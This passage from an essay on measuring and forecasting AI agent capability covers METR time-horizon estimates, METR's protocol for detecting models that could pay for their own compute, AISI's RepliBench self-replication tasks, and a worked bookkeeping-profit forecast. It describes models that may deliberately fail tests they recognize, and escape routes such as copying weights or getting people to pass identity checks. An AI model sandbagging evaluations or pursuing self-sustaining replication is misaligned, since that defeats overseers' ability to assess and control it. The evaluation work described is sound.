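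Equal increases in human time may not mean equal increases in difficulty for an AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling between two and 30 minutes was a poor guide to how fast the next doublings would come.

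Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time-horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some gap is expected, because an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR pays. The estimates may also be wrong even about METR's own tasks, because they are extrapolated from other benchmark scores.

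A forecaster could correct for a constant gap. If the horizon were always 33 times too long, real work would lag the chart by about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If so, the chart's slope is misleading. Alternatively, staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improve.

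### Avoiding false reassurance

An AI that could earn enough to pay for its own computing would no longer depend on an owner who might switch it off. Each of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents would have had to earn about $133 a day to cover the computing it used. As with Kind's bitcoin test, if we wait for the first agent to manage this, the warning could come too late.

In 2024 METR published an example protocol that looks for earlier signs. It covers AI systems that could do serious harm without people being the bottleneck. One ability it mentions is acquiring, paying for and maintaining computer chips at scale. The protocol tests the skills such a system would need with component tasks, which range from looking something up to finding duplicate payments in a company's records, a job that takes a person about a week.

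The protocol sorts the tasks into seven levels. Level 0 contains tasks that take a person one to four minutes, and each further level covers times four times as long. The evaluator adds up the success rates at all levels to get a total *L*, and converts it to hours:

horizon = 4<sup>*L*</sup> / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and on none at higher levels. These rates add up to 3.34, which converts to about 1.7 hours. A developer can track this number and prepare before it reaches a dangerous level.

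Several of the protocol's requirements reduce the risk of judging a dangerous model safe. Evaluators must improve the model's prompts, scaffold and training until another team couldn't quickly do much better. They must allow a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labor would cost. A model that fails on that budget can't do the work more cheaply than a person, so it would struggle to cover its costs by selling that work. Evaluators must also read the failed runs to rule out bugs. If the 95% interval for the score includes the danger threshold, they must repeat the tasks until it no longer does, or treat the model as dangerous.

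The threshold needs a safety margin because a model can improve after the test. In an invented example, an agent needs a horizon of 40 hours to support itself. Better prompting might double the measured horizon, and further training might double it twice more before the next test. The evaluator should then set the threshold at 40 / (2 × 2 × 2), or five hours. METR offered only one threshold, a horizon of one hour, which it called very conservative. Below that, it thought a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1%) unlikely, even after training with up to four times as much computing.

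Leading models have since passed that mark. Using its newer method, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. It still considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, because OpenAI had made no changes to its design or training that seemed critical for risk. In later reports, METR treats the horizon as one piece of evidence among several. The horizon was unusable for GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A judgment can use more evidence than a fixed threshold, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and the 2024 protocol was designed to depend on subjective judgment as little as possible.

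The UK's AI Security Institute took the component approach further with *RepliBench*, which tests whether an AI could copy itself and keep running. It divides this into 86 tasks across four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them on new computers, and staying there long term. Five leading models of the time could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies, so the researchers saw no credible threat yet. The institute has since reported fast increases in these abilities, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

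An agent can pass a test of each part of a task and still fail the whole task. If a plan has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the plan about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming one attempt per step and independent failures. The agent may also lack a skill that none of the separate tests measures, such as noticing that an earlier step has failed. In Vending-Bench, sending orders and setting prices was easy, yet agents stopped selling after they misjudged when a delivery would arrive.

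Failure on a component task can be more informative. METR's component tasks are mostly routine steps that an agent would have to repeat many times, and an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would almost never complete dozens of them in a row. But if the agent can retry and failed attempts do no harm, a 10% success rate gives it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The agent may also get around a step, for example by having a person pass an identity check for it. METR's protocol explicitly includes systems that hire or manipulate people. Failure to set up a lasting copy is more reassuring because that step has no obvious substitute.

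The evaluator also has to know that the model tried. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and a model that recognizes a test could fail on purpose. Chance matters too, because an agent that fails all of 30 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 10%. Ruling out even a 1% success rate takes about 300 failures.

An odd pattern of failures suggests a problem with the test. In another of METR's examples, a model completes only 70% of tasks that take people a few minutes but 20% of those that take weeks. METR tells evaluators to distrust the model's modest score of 2.8 hours, because a model that can do month-long tasks should hardly ever fail the short ones.

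### A full design: one year of AI bookkeeping

Suppose an entrepreneur wants to know how much profit an AI-run bookkeeping service would make in its first year. She expects 100 small businesses to pay $300 a month each. All numbers in this design are invented.

She begins by listing what must happen for a good test score to lead to a profit. Businesses must sign up at that price. The agent must keep their books correctly or ask for help, and its mistakes must not cost too much. Clients must stay, without taking up too much staff time. A test on old records can show how often the agent makes mistakes or asks for help. Insurers and accountants can tell her what mistakes cost. Only real clients can show whether people sign up, phone with questions or leave.

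For the test, one job is one month of one business's books, including the bank statement, receipts and e-mails. Single receipts would be too easy, because much of the difficulty is in matching documents to each other. With the owners' consent, the entrepreneur obtains past records from 300 businesses drawn at random from the kind she hopes to serve. She leaves the files messy, and a person plays the client so that the agent can ask about missing receipts. She keeps the records private and uses them only to choose a model, never to train one.

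A month of bookkeeping passes the test if the books agree with the bank, the tax is right, and no entry is miscategorized in a way that changes the tax bill. It has to meet all three because a client can't use books that are 95% right. Two bookkeepers check each month without knowing who prepared it. They also check the books that human bookkeepers kept for some of the same businesses. If many of those fail too, the standard is too strict. An AI judge could take over some of the checking, but only after it has been corrected against a fresh sample of human verdicts.

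The agent hands 60 of the 300 months to a person. Of the other 240, 12 contain a minor mistake and 3 contain a serious one, such as a missed tax payment. A minor mistake costs the service $200 on average and a serious one $5,000, including refunds and fines.

| Item | Amount per client per month |
|---|---|
| Fee | $300 |
| Computing | −$20 |
| A person finishes 20% of months at $150 each | −$30 |
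| Minor mistakes, 4% at $200 | −$8 |
| Serious mistakes, 1% at $5,000 | −$50 |
| Half an hour of client questions at $50 an hour | −$25 |
| Left over | $167 |

One hundred clients for twelve months bring in 1,200 × $167, or $200,400. After $90,000 for rent, insurance and software and $60,000 for finding clients, the expected profit is $50,400.

Serious mistakes are the rarest outcome in the test but cost more in total than any other item. The test found three in 300, or 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At 0.2% the year's profit would be about $98,000, and at 2.9% the service would lose about $64,000. More test months would be worth paying for, especially from periods such as the year's end when serious mistakes are most likely, as long as she weights those months by how often they normally occur. She can also use the prices to choose a model. One that asks for help in 30%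 of months but halves the rate of serious mistakes would cost $15 more in human work and save $25 in damage, adding $12,000 to the year's profit.

Next she runs a small field check with 20 paying clients for three months. A bookkeeper reviews everything before it reaches the tax office, and staff record every minute they spend on a client, including time spent stepping in when the agent fails. The check is too small to confirm the rate of serious mistakes. If the true rate is 1% per client-month, there is a 55% chance of seeing none in 60 client-months. But the check can reveal a badly wrong assumption. If clients need an hour and a half of conversation a month instead of half an hour, the service will spend another $60,000 a year, more than its expected profit. Three months is also too short to show how many clients will leave. Predicting that with a surrogate index would require records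 from similar services.

The entrepreneur then adds up her uncertainty. Suppose one standard deviation is $34,000 for serious mistakes, $24,000 for staff time and $21,000 for the number of clients. If the three are independent, their squares add up:

√(34,000² + 24,000² + 21,000²) ≈ $47,000

If the errors also follow a bell curve, her forecast is a profit of about $50,000, with an 80% interval from a loss of $10,000 to a profit of $110,000 and a 14% chance of losing money. These figures somewhat understate the uncertainty because they leave out ways the design may be wrong. For example, the 300 businesses that shared their records may keep tidier books than those that will sign up.

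Before the year starts, she writes down when she will stop relying on the forecast. It expires after twelve months, or sooner if the model or the tax rules change. A bookkeeper also audits 25 random client-months every month. If the first 100 contain four or more serious mistakes, she will suspend the forecast and test again, because a true rate of 1% would produce that many less than 2% of the time. She will also make a new forecast if the market fee drops by 10%. If rivals start using the same model and the usual fee falls by $42, to $258, her expected profit disappears even though the agent's work and test score stay the same.
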